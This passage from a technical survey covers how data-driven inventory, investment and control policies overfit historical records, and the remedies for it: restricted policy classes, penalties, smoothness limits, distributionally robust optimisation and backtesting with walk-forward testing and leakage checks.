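where $\bar\mu$ is average demand on the record. The formula balances delivery charges against the cost of carrying and owing stock. The search then had only $S$ left to choose. This rule still learns from the data through $\bar\mu$, but average demand is easier to estimate than the best distance.

The one-parameter rule did better when there were few histories, and the (s, S) rule did better when there were more. With a longer horizon, the (s, S) rule needed fewer histories to overtake the one-parameter rule, because every extra day of demand helps to estimate both $s$ and $S$. With a smaller delivery charge, the formula became a poor approximation and the (s, S) rule did better at practically every record size. Less variable demand reduced the (s, S) rule's estimation error, which also favours it on short records.

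The second comparison had no delivery charge, and the distribution of demand changed from day to day. A single order-up-to level did better than a separate level for each day on short records and worse on longer ones. This time a longer horizon increased the number of histories needed for separate levels to do better, because an extra day gives the single level more data but gives the existing daily levels none. Weaker variation over time also increased that number, while less noisy demand made separate levels preferable at most record sizes. The formula for the five-day shop predicts all three effects.

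In both comparisons, the richer class contained the best policy or nearly did, so it was bound to overtake the simpler class given enough data. When demand depends on past demand, both classes may have a large approximation error, and the richer one may gain less from extra data. The crossing points are also averages over many simulated records, and an owner with one record cannot tell directly whether it is long enough for the richer class to do better.

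### Why counting parameters misleads

A rule with one adjustable number can be extremely flexible, so the owner can't judge a rule's flexibility just by counting its adjustable numbers. Suppose a shop orders ten units if $\sin(\omega d)$ is positive and nothing otherwise, where $d$ is yesterday's demand and $\omega$ is the adjustable number. If the recorded demands are suitably spaced, such as 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, then for any pattern of orders, some value of $\omega$ produces it, however many demands there are.

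Conversely, a long list of daily levels is less flexible than its length suggests, as the horizon-free bound for such lists showed. A policy class is flexible to the extent that it can change the cost on one history without changing it on the others.

### Building inventory structure into a neural network

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba built inventory structure into a neural-network policy. In the base-stock version, the network outputs a target level, and the order is the target minus all stock on hand and on its way, or zero if that is negative. In the coefficient version, the network outputs five weights, and the order is the weighted sum of short- and long-term past demand, short- and long-term forecasts and a constant. The two can also be combined.

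These formulas change which policies training finds easily. A base-stock network, for example, orders less when stock is high without having to learn to do so. Unlike the (s, S) class, the formulas rule out no policies, because a network could in principle learn to undo them.

In simulations, they compared three ways of training a network. Direct optimisation adjusts the weights to lower the total cost on the replayed histories. DDPG and PPO are reinforcement learning methods that also estimate the future cost from each state. They trained on half the histories and used the other half to decide when to stop and which training settings to use. The table gives the excess cost on new histories as a percentage of the best policy's cost, first for a plain network and then for a base-stock network.

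| Demand | Training histories | Direct optimisation | DDPG | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, changing from day to day | 10 | 44.6 → 26.4 | 8.9 → 7.9 | 5.0 → 3.4 |
| Correlated over time | 10 | 7.1 → 6.6 | 12.7 → 7.5 | 19.4 → 10.7 |
| Correlated over time | 5 | 9.5 → 9.7 | 15.1 → 8.3 | 16.8 → 10.9 |

The structure helped in eight of nine cases. It also kept the stock within a narrower range during training, so the reinforcement learning methods visited each state more often and estimated its future cost more accurately.

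With five training histories and base-stock networks, direct optimisation did better than DDPG on the validation histories but worse on new ones. The reported explanation is overfitting, since direct optimisation uses only the total cost of each history and so learns little from comparing days. The difference on new data is only 1.5 points, averaged over three runs, and it reverses with ten training histories. The effect of data is clearer in another test of direct optimisation, with independent demand over about 130 days, where excess cost fell from 8.3% with 5 training histories to 1.8% with 20.

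Alibaba then trained policies on 50,000 product histories of 90 days and tested them on 5,000 histories from a later period. Without structure, DDPG's share of days out of stock was 10.1 percentage points higher than with both formulas, and it kept units in stock 6.1 days longer. Direct optimisation gained much less from the structure. If one percentage point of stockouts counts as two days of stock, as it roughly did in the training objective, the base-stock formula improved the result by about 1.4 days and the coefficient formula worsened it by about 4.3. At this scale, the structure mainly helped a method that is hard to tune, which is useful but provides little evidence about overfitting.

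Field results were positive too. In July 2024, Alibaba tried the policy on 10% of its imported products. Compared with the rest, their stockout rate fell by 0.83% and their time in stock by 9.5 days. But the company had picked products with problems, which tend to improve anyway. After a wide rollout in April 2025, Alibaba simulated what the old algorithm would have done under the same delivery conditions. Under the new policy, imported products spent one day less in stock and domestic products two days less, with about the same stockout rate. By October 2025, the policy managed over a million combinations of product and warehouse. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the structure, because the old system differed in other ways.

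### Penalties and early stopping

A *penalty* keeps the large class but charges the policy for using its flexibility. In the five-day shop, the owner could choose each day's order $q_t$ to minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(q_t-d_{i,t})^2+\lambda(q_t-\bar d)^2 ,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of all demands on record. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q_t=\frac{\bar d_t+\lambda\bar d}{1+\lambda},$$

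where $\bar d_t$ is the average for that day of the week. With $\lambda=0$, each day gets its own average, and with a very large $\lambda$ all days get the same order.

After eight weeks, the best $\lambda$ is 0.9, which puts 53% of the weight on the day's own average. This gives an excess cost of 0.70, compared with 1.13 for separate orders and 1.23 for a single order. The best $\lambda$ is $7.2/N$, so the penalty should shrink as data accumulate. The policy has five numbers, but its generalisation gap is that of a policy with 3.1 free parameters.

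Early stopping has a similar effect. Suppose every day's order starts at $\bar d$ and each step moves it a tenth of the remaining distance towards that day's own average. After seven steps, the orders have moved 52% of the way, almost exactly as far as the best penalty would move them. After a hundred steps, they have practically reached the separate averages. Choosing the number of steps is therefore similar to choosing $\lambda$.

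Neural networks do not obey this formula, but patterns common to many histories tend to push the weights in the same direction, so the network often learns them first. Early stopping removed most of the overfitting in Reppen and Soner's experiment with a hundred stocks. However, the validation histories used to decide when to stop cannot also train the policy, which hurts performance when there are only twenty histories.

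### Smoothness limits

Under a *Lipschitz limit* of $L$, decisions in two situations a distance $r$ apart can differ by at most $Lr$. In the production example, the memorising policy made 57 units after 48 preorders and 69 after 55, or about 1.7 more units for each additional preorder. The best policy makes one more unit for each additional preorder, so a limit of 1 allows it but forbids the memorising policy. As the record grows and preorder figures lie closer together, the limit forces the policy to average over more products.

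This works less well in finance. In the ten-stock problem of Baros and colleagues, each first-period return lies between −100% and +100%, so two histories are typically about 2.6 apart. A limit of 1 then lets the investor's position change by 2.6 between them, although the best position is only 0.93 and never changes. With a hundred stocks, two histories are typically 8.2 apart. A limit tight enough to prevent memorising would leave the policy almost unable to react.

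Good financial policies may also need to change abruptly. Someone with an option that can be exercised at any time should wait on one side of a price boundary and exercise on the other. An investor who pays a fixed fee per trade should leave the portfolio alone until it has drifted far enough, then trade all at once. The (s, S) rule with $s=5$ and $S=10$ has a similar jump, since it orders nothing when there are five units in stock and six units when there are four.

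Even when the best policy is smooth, the right limit on how sharply it responds to its inputs may change over time. Suppose a bank hedges a call option (a right to buy a share at a fixed price) on a \$100 share that typically moves 1% a day. When the share is near the fixed price, the hedge should change by about 0.05 shares for each dollar the share price moves with 63 trading days left, and by about 0.40 with one day left. A single limit high enough for the last day is about eight times as high as needed at the start.

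### An entropy penalty on the network's weights

Baros and colleagues penalise a network's weights instead of its decisions. They use a separate network for each date, with one hidden layer whose output is the average of its units' contributions. The order of the units doesn't matter, so the policy depends only on the distribution $m_t$ of their weights. Working backwards from the last date, training chooses $m_t$ to minimise

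$$\text{average historical cost from date } t \text{ onwards}\;+\;\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(m_t\,\|\,\gamma).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed reference distribution, $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far $m_t$ is from $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ spreads a weight evenly between 0 and 1, confining the weight to an interval a thousandth as wide gives a divergence of $\ln 1000\approx6.9$, and fixing it at one exact value makes the divergence infinite. Memorising a record typically requires finely tuned weights, so the penalty discourages it.

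The minimiser has the form

$$m_t(\theta)\;\propto\;\gamma(\theta)\,e^{-g_t(\theta)/\tau},$$

where $g_t(\theta)$ is the effect on the average historical cost of adding a small share of units with weights $\theta$. Each of the $N$ histories contributes only $1/N$ of $g_t$, so replacing one changes the exponent by an amount of order $1/(N\tau)$. The policy hardly changes, and its cost on a history is nearly what it would have been if training had never used that history. The average generalisation gap is therefore at most of order $1/(N\tau)$, which is $1/N$ for a fixed penalty.

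A stronger penalty narrows the gap but pulls the policy away from the lowest cost, and the bound on this bias grows in proportion to $\tau$. The sum of the gap and the bias is smallest when $\tau$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, and both are then of order $1/\sqrt N$. The bias also depends on the divergence of the unpenalised policy it is measured against. If that policy memorises each new history, its divergence can grow with the record, and the $1/\sqrt N$ rate is no longer guaranteed.

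A policy with a small gap can still perform poorly, because training at each date starts from the states that a reference rule produces. If the reference rule always brings a reservoir to the same level by June, the June policy is not trained on other levels, even though the new policy's earlier decisions may lead to them. Baros and colleagues recommend a reference rule that explores many states.

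Their bound on the gap relies on these main assumptions:

- The remaining cost is convex in the distribution of weights. This holds if the state update is linear and the costs are convex, but a delivery charge violates it.
- Costs grow no faster than the square of the state and the decision, and the state update changes gradually.
- The reference distribution has very thin tails.
- The disturbances have finite moments up to order $4T+14$, which is 22 for two periods and 214 for fifty. Daily stock returns are often thought to have fewer than five.

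Neither numerical example satisfies all of these conditions. In the ten-stock problem, for example, the investor's loss grows exponentially as wealth falls. The penalised policy's gap was still small and fell roughly like $1/N$ at every network width tested, starting from only eight histories. Without the penalty, the gap was very large. But a strong penalty can push the policy towards never buying shares, which would leave no gap, so the result shows that the policy is stable but doesn't show that it invests well.

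The steering problem is more convincing because readers can see the resulting paths. It is not convex, since the decision is an angle and the craft must avoid an obstacle. After training on 100 wind histories, the penalised policy went round the obstacle by following the wind. With 1,000 new winds, it also steered the craft close to the target from areas that no training path had visited. The unpenalised policy had hit the obstacle.

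### Stability across sampled decision problems

The argument about replacing one history also works for other penalties. *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) considers an agent that trains on $N$ sampled decision problems, each with its own costs and dynamics, and then faces a new one. The penalty pushes the policy towards choosing all actions with equal probability. In its simplest form, the argument has four steps.

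1. Let $x^*$ minimise the penalised average cost over all $N$ problems, and let $x'$ minimise it with one problem left out.
2. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ makes the penalised cost rise by at least $\lambda\|x-x^*\|^2$ as $x$ moves away from $x^*$. On the full sample, $x'$ is therefore worse than $x^*$ by at least $\lambda\|x'-x^*\|^2$.
3. Since $x'$ is best for the other problems, it can only be worse because of the omitted one, which has a weight of $1/N$. If the cost of a problem changes by at most $B$ per unit of distance, $x'$ is worse by at most $B\|x'-x^*\|/N$.
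4. Together, these give $\|x'-x^*\|\le B/(\lambda N)$, so leaving out one problem changes the cost of any problem by at most $B^2/(\lambda N)$.

This bound has the same form as the entropy bound, with $\lambda$ in place of $\tau$. Proofs of step 2 usually rely on convexity, which sequential decision problems lack. Tamar and colleagues instead derive step 2 from how fast a known algorithm converges on the penalised problem.

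For sequential problems, guarantees for penalties also require different decision problems to produce similar histories with comparable probabilities. Otherwise, one problem could determine the policy in situations that no other problem reaches. The constant that measures how much the probabilities differ can grow exponentially with the horizon. Replay is the extreme case, because recorded histories that already differ on the first day have no later situations in common. A penalty that treats each situation separately then gives no guarantee, so the owner needs a limit that links decisions across situations, such as an order-up-to level or a smoothness limit.

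Tamar and colleagues also show that unpenalised empirical optimisation can perform badly when the policy may depend on the entire history. Each of their $2^T$ decision problems has its own code of $T$ binary digits, which the agent sees one at a time (with occasional errors) before making a decision that depends on the code. If the agent trains on $2^T$ problems drawn uniformly at random, about 37% of the codes never appear. When it later meets a missing code, it acts as if it were facing one of the training problems and may well choose wrongly. With 20 digits, even a million training problems leave many codes unseen. Without further assumptions, any guarantee for unpenalised optimisation must therefore require an amount of data that grows exponentially with $T$. A penalty does not supply the missing information, so the agent can only do well if problems with similar codes call for similar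 decisions and the policy class reflects this.

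## Does planning for distributions near the observed one help?

Small classes and penalties make a policy treat similar situations alike. The owner can get a similar effect by asking the policy to do well not only on the record but also on data that differ slightly from it. *Distributionally robust optimisation* chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case expected cost over all distributions close to the recorded one:

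$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \max_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_Q\big[\ell(\pi,\mathbf d)\big].$$

Here $\hat P$ is the empirical distribution of the recorded histories, $W$ is a distance between distributions, and the *radius* $\varepsilon$ sets the degree of caution. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives empirical optimisation. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the owner also prepares for distributions further from $\hat P$.

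### Moving probability

The Wasserstein distance, which appeared earlier as a way to compare sources of histories, measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose a shop has recorded demands of 4, 6 and 11, each with probability one third. To get a distribution on 4, 6 and 14, we move a third of the probability by 3 units, which is an average move of 1. In general,

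$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb E_\gamma\,\|d-d'\|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing demands $d$ from $P$ with demands $d'$ from $Q$. In the example $W_1$ is 1 and $W_2$ is $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. The limiting version $W_\infty$ is the longest move that any probability has to make, which is 3 here.

The choice of $p$ matters. In the one-day ordering problem, each leftover unit costs 1 and each missing unit costs 9. With three past demands, empirical optimisation orders the largest, 11, at a historical cost of 4. The table shows the robust orders for a radius of 1.

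| Distributions the owner prepares for | Order | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| The record only | 11 | 4.0 |
| Every demand moves by at most 1 ($W_\infty$) | 11.8 | 5.8 |
| Demands move by 1 on average ($W_1$) | 11 | 13.0 |
| The same, but demand never exceeds 12 | 11.8 | 5.8 |

In the second row, a radius of $\varepsilon$ gives an order of $11+0.8\varepsilon$ and a predicted cost of $4+1.8\varepsilon$, so both increase with the radius. In the third row, the radius changes only the predicted cost. The worst case moves a tiny share of the probability to an enormous demand, where each extra unit of demand costs 9 whatever the shop ordered. This adds $9\varepsilon$ to the predicted cost of every order, so the ranking of orders doesn't change.

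*On Distributionally Robust Multistage Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Sun, 2022) proves a general version of this. If the cost changes by at most $l$ for each unit of change in the disturbance, the worst case under $W_1$ adds at most $l\varepsilon$. This added term can distinguish between policies whose costs differ in their sensitivity to small changes in the data. A memorising policy is extremely sensitive because its decisions fit only the exact values on record.

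### A set of histories around each recorded one

Bertsimas and colleagues, whose supplier earlier memorised preorder figures, use this idea to repair empirical optimisation for sequences of decisions. They surround each recorded history with all histories within $\varepsilon$ of it, find the policy's worst cost in each set, and minimise the average:

$$\min_\pi\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{\|\mathbf z-\mathbf d_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(\pi,\mathbf z).$$

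The policy must also meet every constraint, such as serving all demand, on every history in every set. They prove that this method is the same as distributionally robust optimisation with the $W_\infty$ distance.

The earlier example of the producer shows why it blocks anticipation. The producer had recorded 48 preorders followed by a second demand of 9 for product C, and 55 preorders followed by a second demand of 14 for product D. With a radius of 4, the set around C contains preorders from 44 to 52 and second demands from 5 to 13. The set around D contains preorders from 51 to 59 and second demands from 10 to 18.

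1. A rule that works only at exactly 48 preorders no longer helps, because it must also work at 47.9 and 51.3.
2. A producer who sees 51.5 preorders could be in either set, and must choose one quantity for both.
3. With the squared penalty, the best compromise is to plan for a second demand of 11.5, halfway between 9 and 14. The producer has started to average over products, as the best policy does.

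With more products the sets overlap more, as long as the radius does not shrink too fast. Bertsimas and colleagues shrink it in proportion to $N^{-1/\max(3,\,d+1)}$, where $d$ is the number of values in a history. For two values this is $N^{-1/3}$, so the number of products with preorders inside a given set still grows like $N^{2/3}$. For ten values, halving the radius takes about 2,000 times as many histories.

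Their main theorem covers problems with linear costs and constraints, where disturbances can depend on their past in any way. It assumes that very large disturbances are rare enough (a normal distribution qualifies but an exponential one does not) and that the decisions stay in proportion to the largest disturbance in the sets. Under these assumptions, the predicted cost ends up between two bounds as the record grows. For the supplier problem, both bounds equal the true optimum if some optimal production rule is continuous. The theorem does not require restricting the policy class, even though empirical optimisation over the same unrestricted class fails at any record size.

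The bounds can differ when a small change in demand has a large effect. Suppose a shop must order whole units and cover all demand, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One unit is always enough, but the sets around demands such as 0.99 reach above 1, so the robust method orders 2 units, however long the record. If demands near 1 are rare enough, the method correctly settles on 1.

The theorem also guarantees little for records of realistic size. Bertsimas and colleagues bound the cost of any policy on new histories that fall inside the sets. For histories of two values, the bound's error term is $\log N/N^{1/12}$ times the largest cost, where $N$ is the number of histories in the record. That factor stays above 1 until $N$ reaches about $10^{20}$, so the case for using the method on short records has to come from experiments.

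### What the experiments showed

In one experiment, a shop ordered a single product for ten days. Demand was about 200 a day and depended on earlier demand. Each day's order was a constant plus a weighted sum of past demands, so the ordering rule had 55 adjustable numbers. Bertsimas and colleagues drew 100 records of each size and tested the resulting rules on 10,000 new histories. The table shows the average cost for moderately correlated demand, where the best possible cost is about 206.

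| Past histories | Empirical optimisation | Robust sets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 295.1 | 210.3 |
| 25 | 212.7 | 207.8 |
| 50 | 207.8 | 206.9 |
| 100 | 206.3 | 206.3 |

About 200 of the 206 is the price of the goods, which no policy can avoid. The other 6 or so is the unavoidable cost of holding and shortages. With ten histories, the robust rule's excess of about 4 is substantial next to that 6, but much smaller than empirical optimisation's excess of about 89. By 100 histories, the two methods differ by at most 0.1 in all six versions of the problem. For a fixed class like this one, robustness helps mostly when there are few histories.

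In the same experiment, the policy based on the $W_1$ distance had an average cost of about 5,800 at every record size, exactly what a shop would pay if it never ordered anything. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that under $W_p$ with finite $p$, a policy must meet the constraints on every history that the planner considers possible, however far it lies from the record, because the worst case can always move a small amount of probability there. Here that meant all demands from zero to infinity. An order that rises with past demand would eventually exceed the shop's capacity, so the rule could not react to demand. The linear approximation of the holding and shortage costs then made ordering appear to have no benefit. This failure comes from combining $W_1$ with linear rules and an unknown upper limit on demand, so it is not evidence against $W_1$ in general.

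In the other experiment, a magazine publisher supplies two to four retailers on Sunday and can restock them on Wednesday. Each recorded first-half demand got its own region and its own restocking decision, so the policy class grew with the record. With a radius of zero, the historical cost did not appear to approach the true optimum even with 800 past weeks. With a suitable radius, the policies did clearly better on new data than two common alternatives, one that assumed demand in the two halves of the week was independent and one that fitted a linear model of demand.

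The test put those rival methods at a disadvantage, though. Demand in the first half of the week had a mean of 6 before truncation at zero, and mean demand in the second half was twice the square of the distance between first-half demand and 6. Second-half demand was therefore high after either an unusually good or bad start, and a straight line fitted to such data is almost flat. A planner who guessed the right shape for the model would probably have come closer.

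### Guarantees for the predicted cost

Many robust methods aim for a different kind of guarantee, that the policy will cost no more than predicted. If the set of distributions contains the true one, the true expected cost cannot exceed the worst case over the set. These methods therefore choose a radius large enough for the set to include the true distribution with, say, 95% probability.

Zhang and Sun do this for problems with many stages, using a separate $W_1$ set around the recorded disturbances of each stage and assuming that the stages are independent. Every set must contain the true distribution for its stage. With twelve stages, eleven of them uncertain, each set must do so with probability about 99.5% for all of them to do so with probability 95%. If the disturbances have only three finite moments, this takes about eleven times as much data per stage as a problem with one uncertain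 stage or, with the same data, a radius about 3.3 times as large.

Zhang and Sun also compare planning for nearby distributions with planning for the worst outcome at every stage, which becomes more cautious as data accumulate. For exponential costs with a mean of 1, the largest of 100 recorded values averages 5.2 and the largest of 1,000 averages 7.5. The worst case over nearby distributions adds at most the sum of $l\varepsilon$ over the stages, which the planner can lower by choosing a smaller radius. Zhang and Sun report that, when data were few, their models could do better on new data than both ordinary stochastic models and fully robust ones in tests on inventories of several goods and on power planning with hydroelectric and thermal plants.

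Zhang, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Policy Learning for Perturbance-wise Linear Quadratic Control Problem*, apply the idea to systems in which the next state is a linear function of the state, the decision and a random disturbance, and the cost is quadratic. They use a $W_2$ set around $M$ recorded disturbances. To make the problem solvable, they also consider a version without a hard limit, in which the worst case may move the disturbances any distance but pays $\lambda$ times the squared distance. Suppose the state would be 3 without the disturbance, the cost is the square of the next state, and a recorded disturbance was 1. With $\lambda=5$, the worst case maximises

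$$(3+w)^2-5(w-1)^2,$$

which gives $w=2$. The planner prepares for a disturbance of 2 where the record has 1. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the worst case closer to the record, and with $\lambda\le1$ it would be infinitely bad. The best policy in this version is still a linear function of the state plus a constant, so it is cheap to compute.

If disturbances are independent and have light tails, then with a finite record the robust policy's expected cost is at most its predicted worst case, with a chosen probability $1-\beta$. Under the same assumptions, the predicted cost converges to the true optimum if the radius shrinks to zero as the record grows and the failure probabilities $\beta$ have a finite sum over all record sizes.

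However, the radius in the finite-sample result looks too small. For a disturbance with one component, it shrinks like $1/\sqrt M$. Suppose the disturbance is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The recorded share of ones is typically off by $0.5/\sqrt M$. Moving that much probability by one unit gives a $W_2$ distance of $\sqrt{0.5/\sqrt M}$, which shrinks only like $M^{-1/4}$. With a long enough record, the true distribution will therefore usually lie outside the set, whatever the constant in the formula. This kind of formula is correct for $W_1$. The consistency result should still hold with a radius that shrinks more slowly.

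### When a robust formulation is the best one

So far the shape of the set has been chosen for convenience, but the robust predictions that Sutter and colleagues use to limit out-of-sample disappointment, described earlier, rely on one particular set. With it, the chance that the true expected cost exceeds the forecast shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-rT}$, where $T$ is the length of the record and the owner chooses $r$. Of all the methods that meet this requirement when turning data into a decision and a forecast, theirs gives the lowest forecast in the limit of a long record, whatever the true distribution.

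The result needs these assumptions:

- The true distribution belongs to a known family with a finite number of parameters, of the type statisticians call exponential.
- A summary of fixed size captures everything the record says about the parameters.
- The probability that this summary is misleading shrinks exponentially with the length of the record, at a known rate for each kind of error (a *large deviation principle*).
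- The recorded data and the future data come from the same source.

The data may be a single history with dependence over time, such as a Markov chain, and the cost need not be convex. The known rates determine the shape of the set. For independent demands with finitely many possible values, the set contains the distributions from which the record's Kullback–Leibler divergence (relative entropy) is at most $r$, so it is not a Wasserstein ball.

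Suppose 20 of 100 recorded days were busy and the owner picks $r=0.05$, which makes the chance of disappointment very roughly $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. If busy days are the costly ones, the owner should plan as if 34% of days were busy. If 200 of 1,000 days were busy, the same $r$ still means planning for 34%, but the chance of disappointment falls to about $e^{-50}$. Few owners would plan so cautiously to get that much certainty. Lowering $r$ to 0.005 keeps the chance near 0.7% and reduces the planned share of busy days to 24%, but the theorem no longer applies if the owner keeps lowering $r$ as the data grow. For independent data, Sutter and colleagues report a related result: when the chance of disappointment need only shrink more slowly than exponentially, the best method is empirical optimisation with a penalty on the variance of the cost.

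The theorem therefore justifies robust optimisation for someone whose costs must not exceed a forecast, such as a shop with a fixed budget. It does not show that the robust decision has the lowest expected cost.

### How cautious is too cautious?

Making the set large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability can lead to overly cautious decisions. For example, suppose an investor can hold a stock or keep cash at no interest. The stock's recorded returns average 0.03% a day, with a standard deviation of 1%. After ten years, or 2,500 trading days, the standard error of that average is 0.02%. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the difference between their means, so a set that contains the true distribution with 95% probability needs a radius of about 0.04% or more. Such a set includes distributions with an average return of zero or less, so the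 decision with the best worst case is to hold only cash.

In *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*, Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026) make the same point about planning for a range of average returns. The investor should act as if the average return is the value in the range closest to zero. If the range includes zero, they never invest, even if they think a positive return is more likely.

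The usual reply is that the set need not contain the true distribution. Sutter and colleagues treat the set as a way of turning data into decisions and judge it only by the results. Bertsimas and colleagues chose the radius by *five-fold cross-validation*, which splits the record into five parts and tests each candidate radius on each part after training on the other four. In the magazine experiment, the radius chosen this way did nearly as well as the one that performed best on the test data.

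But the radius is then also fitted to the historical data. In the ten-day inventory problem, the search covered 36 values of the radius, and with ten histories each test part held only two. The procedure still worked there, probably because neighbouring radii give similar policies, which leaves the search few distinct options. Theoretical formulas for the radius are of little practical help because they contain constants that depend on the unknown distribution, as Zhang and Sun acknowledge.

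Another objection is that models with many stages can be too cautious. Zhang and Sun's model picks a new worst distribution at each stage, after the previous decisions. A shop would have to prepare for low demand on mornings when the shelves are full and high demand on mornings when they are empty, although its customers do not know how much stock it has. No single demand distribution does both, so the owner gives up profit to guard against something that cannot happen if the source is stable. In its defence, choosing the worst case stage by stage allows the planner to work backwards from the last day, and a plan made today remains the best plan tomorrow. The extra caution may also be worth having if the source changes over time.

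### Uncertainty that does not fade

Policies can also become less cautious too quickly. A common way to train a robust policy is to simulate many histories, each with a different value of an unknown parameter, such as a share price's *volatility* (how much it moves from day to day). The policy observes the prices but not the parameter. Early in a history, it has to perform reasonably well across many possible values. Later, it can estimate the parameter from past prices. Because the parameter never changes within a simulated history, training rewards the policy for relying completely on that estimate. If the real market then changes, the policy is slow to adapt.

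Mueller and colleagues propose *stationary ambiguity* as a remedy. Let $X_t$ be the hidden parameter on day $t$ and $Y_{\le t}$ everything observed so far. The belief

$$\pi_t=\mathbb P(X_t\in\cdot\mid Y_{\le t})$$

should be a stationary process, so that the policy may be more or less certain at different times but does not become more certain merely because time has passed. In their main version, the simulator redraws the parameter with a probability of 1% each day, and the policy watches a stretch of prices before it starts to trade. Stationarity alone isn't enough. If the parameter never changes and the policy has already seen an endless past, its uncertainty is constant at zero.

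They tested this on hedging, in which a bank that has sold an option trades the share to offset its losses. Both kinds of policy received 64 days of simulated prices and then hedged for 64 days. The table gives the risk, a weighted average that emphasises large losses, as a percentage of the starting share price.

| Simulated test | Parameter fixed in training | Parameter redrawn in training |
|---|---|---|
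| Volatility never changes within a history | 10.31 | 10.33 |
| Volatility changes occasionally | 10.19 | 10.15 |
| The change that most favours redrawing | 16.42 | 14.94 |
| The case that most favours a fixed parameter | 5.42 | 5.93 |

On average the two are almost equal, since large changes are rare even in the second row. Redrawing protects against a sudden rise in volatility but gives a worse hedge when markets stay calm. Redrawing too often also hurts, because the simulated prices no longer resemble periods of steady volatility.

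Mueller and colleagues ran a test on real data, using the shares that were in the S&P 100, an index of large American companies, in December 2015. They fitted the spread of volatilities to prices from 2006 to 2015, trained one policy of each kind for ten types of option, and tested them on 128-day periods from 2016 to 2025. They also included two standard hedging formulas that use a volatility estimated from past prices. One formula weights all days equally, and the other gives more weight to recent days.

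For four common options, including plain calls and puts, all four methods did about equally well, with the fixed-parameter policy slightly ahead. For the other six, the policy trained with redrawing had the lowest risk, often by a wide margin. It also did best overall in the tenth of periods with the largest swings in volatility, where the formula that favours recent days beat the fixed-parameter policy for five of the ten options.

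Two things weaken this evidence. The test periods overlap, ten years contain only about twenty separate periods of 128 days, and large shares tend to move together, so a few episodes, such as the crash of March 2020, may account for much of the difference. The comparison may also be unfair to the fixed-parameter policy, because a bank could retrain it every day on recent prices, which would probably narrow the gap. Mueller and colleagues did not test this because it would have meant training a new policy for every share and every day.

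## How can a policy be selected and tested on the same record?

The last experiment trained the hedging policies on prices up to 2015 and tested them on prices from 2016 onwards. A fair test needs disturbances that had no influence on the choice of policy, so a chosen policy's historical cost cannot serve as one. For example, the producer who memorised past products had a historical cost of 0 however long the record was, but an expected cost of 32. Most owners, however, have only one record for both choosing and testing a policy.

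### Holding back the final years

An owner with twenty years of data can choose a policy on the first sixteen and replay it on the last four. If the source has not changed and the owner runs this test only once, the cost in those four years is an unbiased estimate of the policy's expected cost. Such a test can expose a bad policy. *Efficient Reservoir Management through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a study of India's Bansagar reservoir, trained a neural-network policy in a simulator that used the real record. The policy did poorly when tested on real data, and the suggested explanation was overfitting.

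A short test is very noisy, though. Suppose the shop that pays the square of its ordering error has a record of ten independent, normally distributed demands with a standard deviation of 3. If the owner orders the average of eight demands and tests that order on the other two, the expected cost is about 10.1, but the test result has a standard deviation of about 10.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, add several objections to holding out data in finance. Anyone designing a trading strategy already knows roughly how markets behaved in the held-out years, and that knowledge can shape the design. Holding out the end of the record also means choosing the strategy without the observations most relevant to the future. The paper cites a rule of thumb against holding out data when there are fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about twenty years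 of data for a strategy that trades weekly.

### Walking forward and rotating the test block

*Walk-forward testing* uses more of the record. The owner fits a policy on years 1–10 and tests it on year 11, then fits a new one on years 2–11 and tests it on year 12, continuing to year 20. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) credits the method to Pardo's 1992 work. The average over the ten test years estimates the cost of a procedure that refits every year on the latest ten years, not the cost of any single policy. This estimate is useful if the owner intends to keep refitting, especially when conditions change.

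Cross-validation, which Bertsimas and colleagues used to choose a radius, can also estimate what a policy will cost. The owner averages the costs on the held-out blocks and then refits on the whole record. With the ten demands above, leaving out one at a time gives an average test cost of 10.0. The order fitted to all ten has an expected cost of 9.9, while its historical cost averages 8.1. The standard deviation of the cross-validated estimate is 4.7, about half that of the two-day test. The owner has to repeat any tuning, such as choosing a penalty or a radius, within each training part, since otherwise the test blocks influence the choice.

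### How test data leak into training

Randomly chosen test days work when days are independent and nothing carries over from one day to the next. In the table of twelve days, F marks a day used for fitting, T a test day and a dash a day that the owner discards.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | F | T | F | F | T | F | T | F | F | F | T | F |
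| Block with gaps | F | F | F | – | T | T | T | – | F | F | F | F |
| Walk-forward, first step | F | F | F | F | – | T | T | | | | | |
| Walk-forward, second step | | | F | F | F | F | – | T | T | | | |

In the random split, every test day lies between two fitted days. Suppose demand has a standard deviation of 1 and a day-to-day correlation of 0.9, with no seasonal pattern. The owner still sets the order for each calendar date to the average of demand on the days before and after. On the random test days, this rule has a mean squared error of 0.105. Next year, when demand is unrelated to this year's, its error is 1.905. Always ordering the mean demand would give an error of 1.

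Stock causes a second leak. To compute the morning stock on day 6, the owner needs the demand on day 5, so the cost of a fitted day depends on a test day. The same leak occurs at the edge of a block if an order placed on day 4 arrives on day 6.

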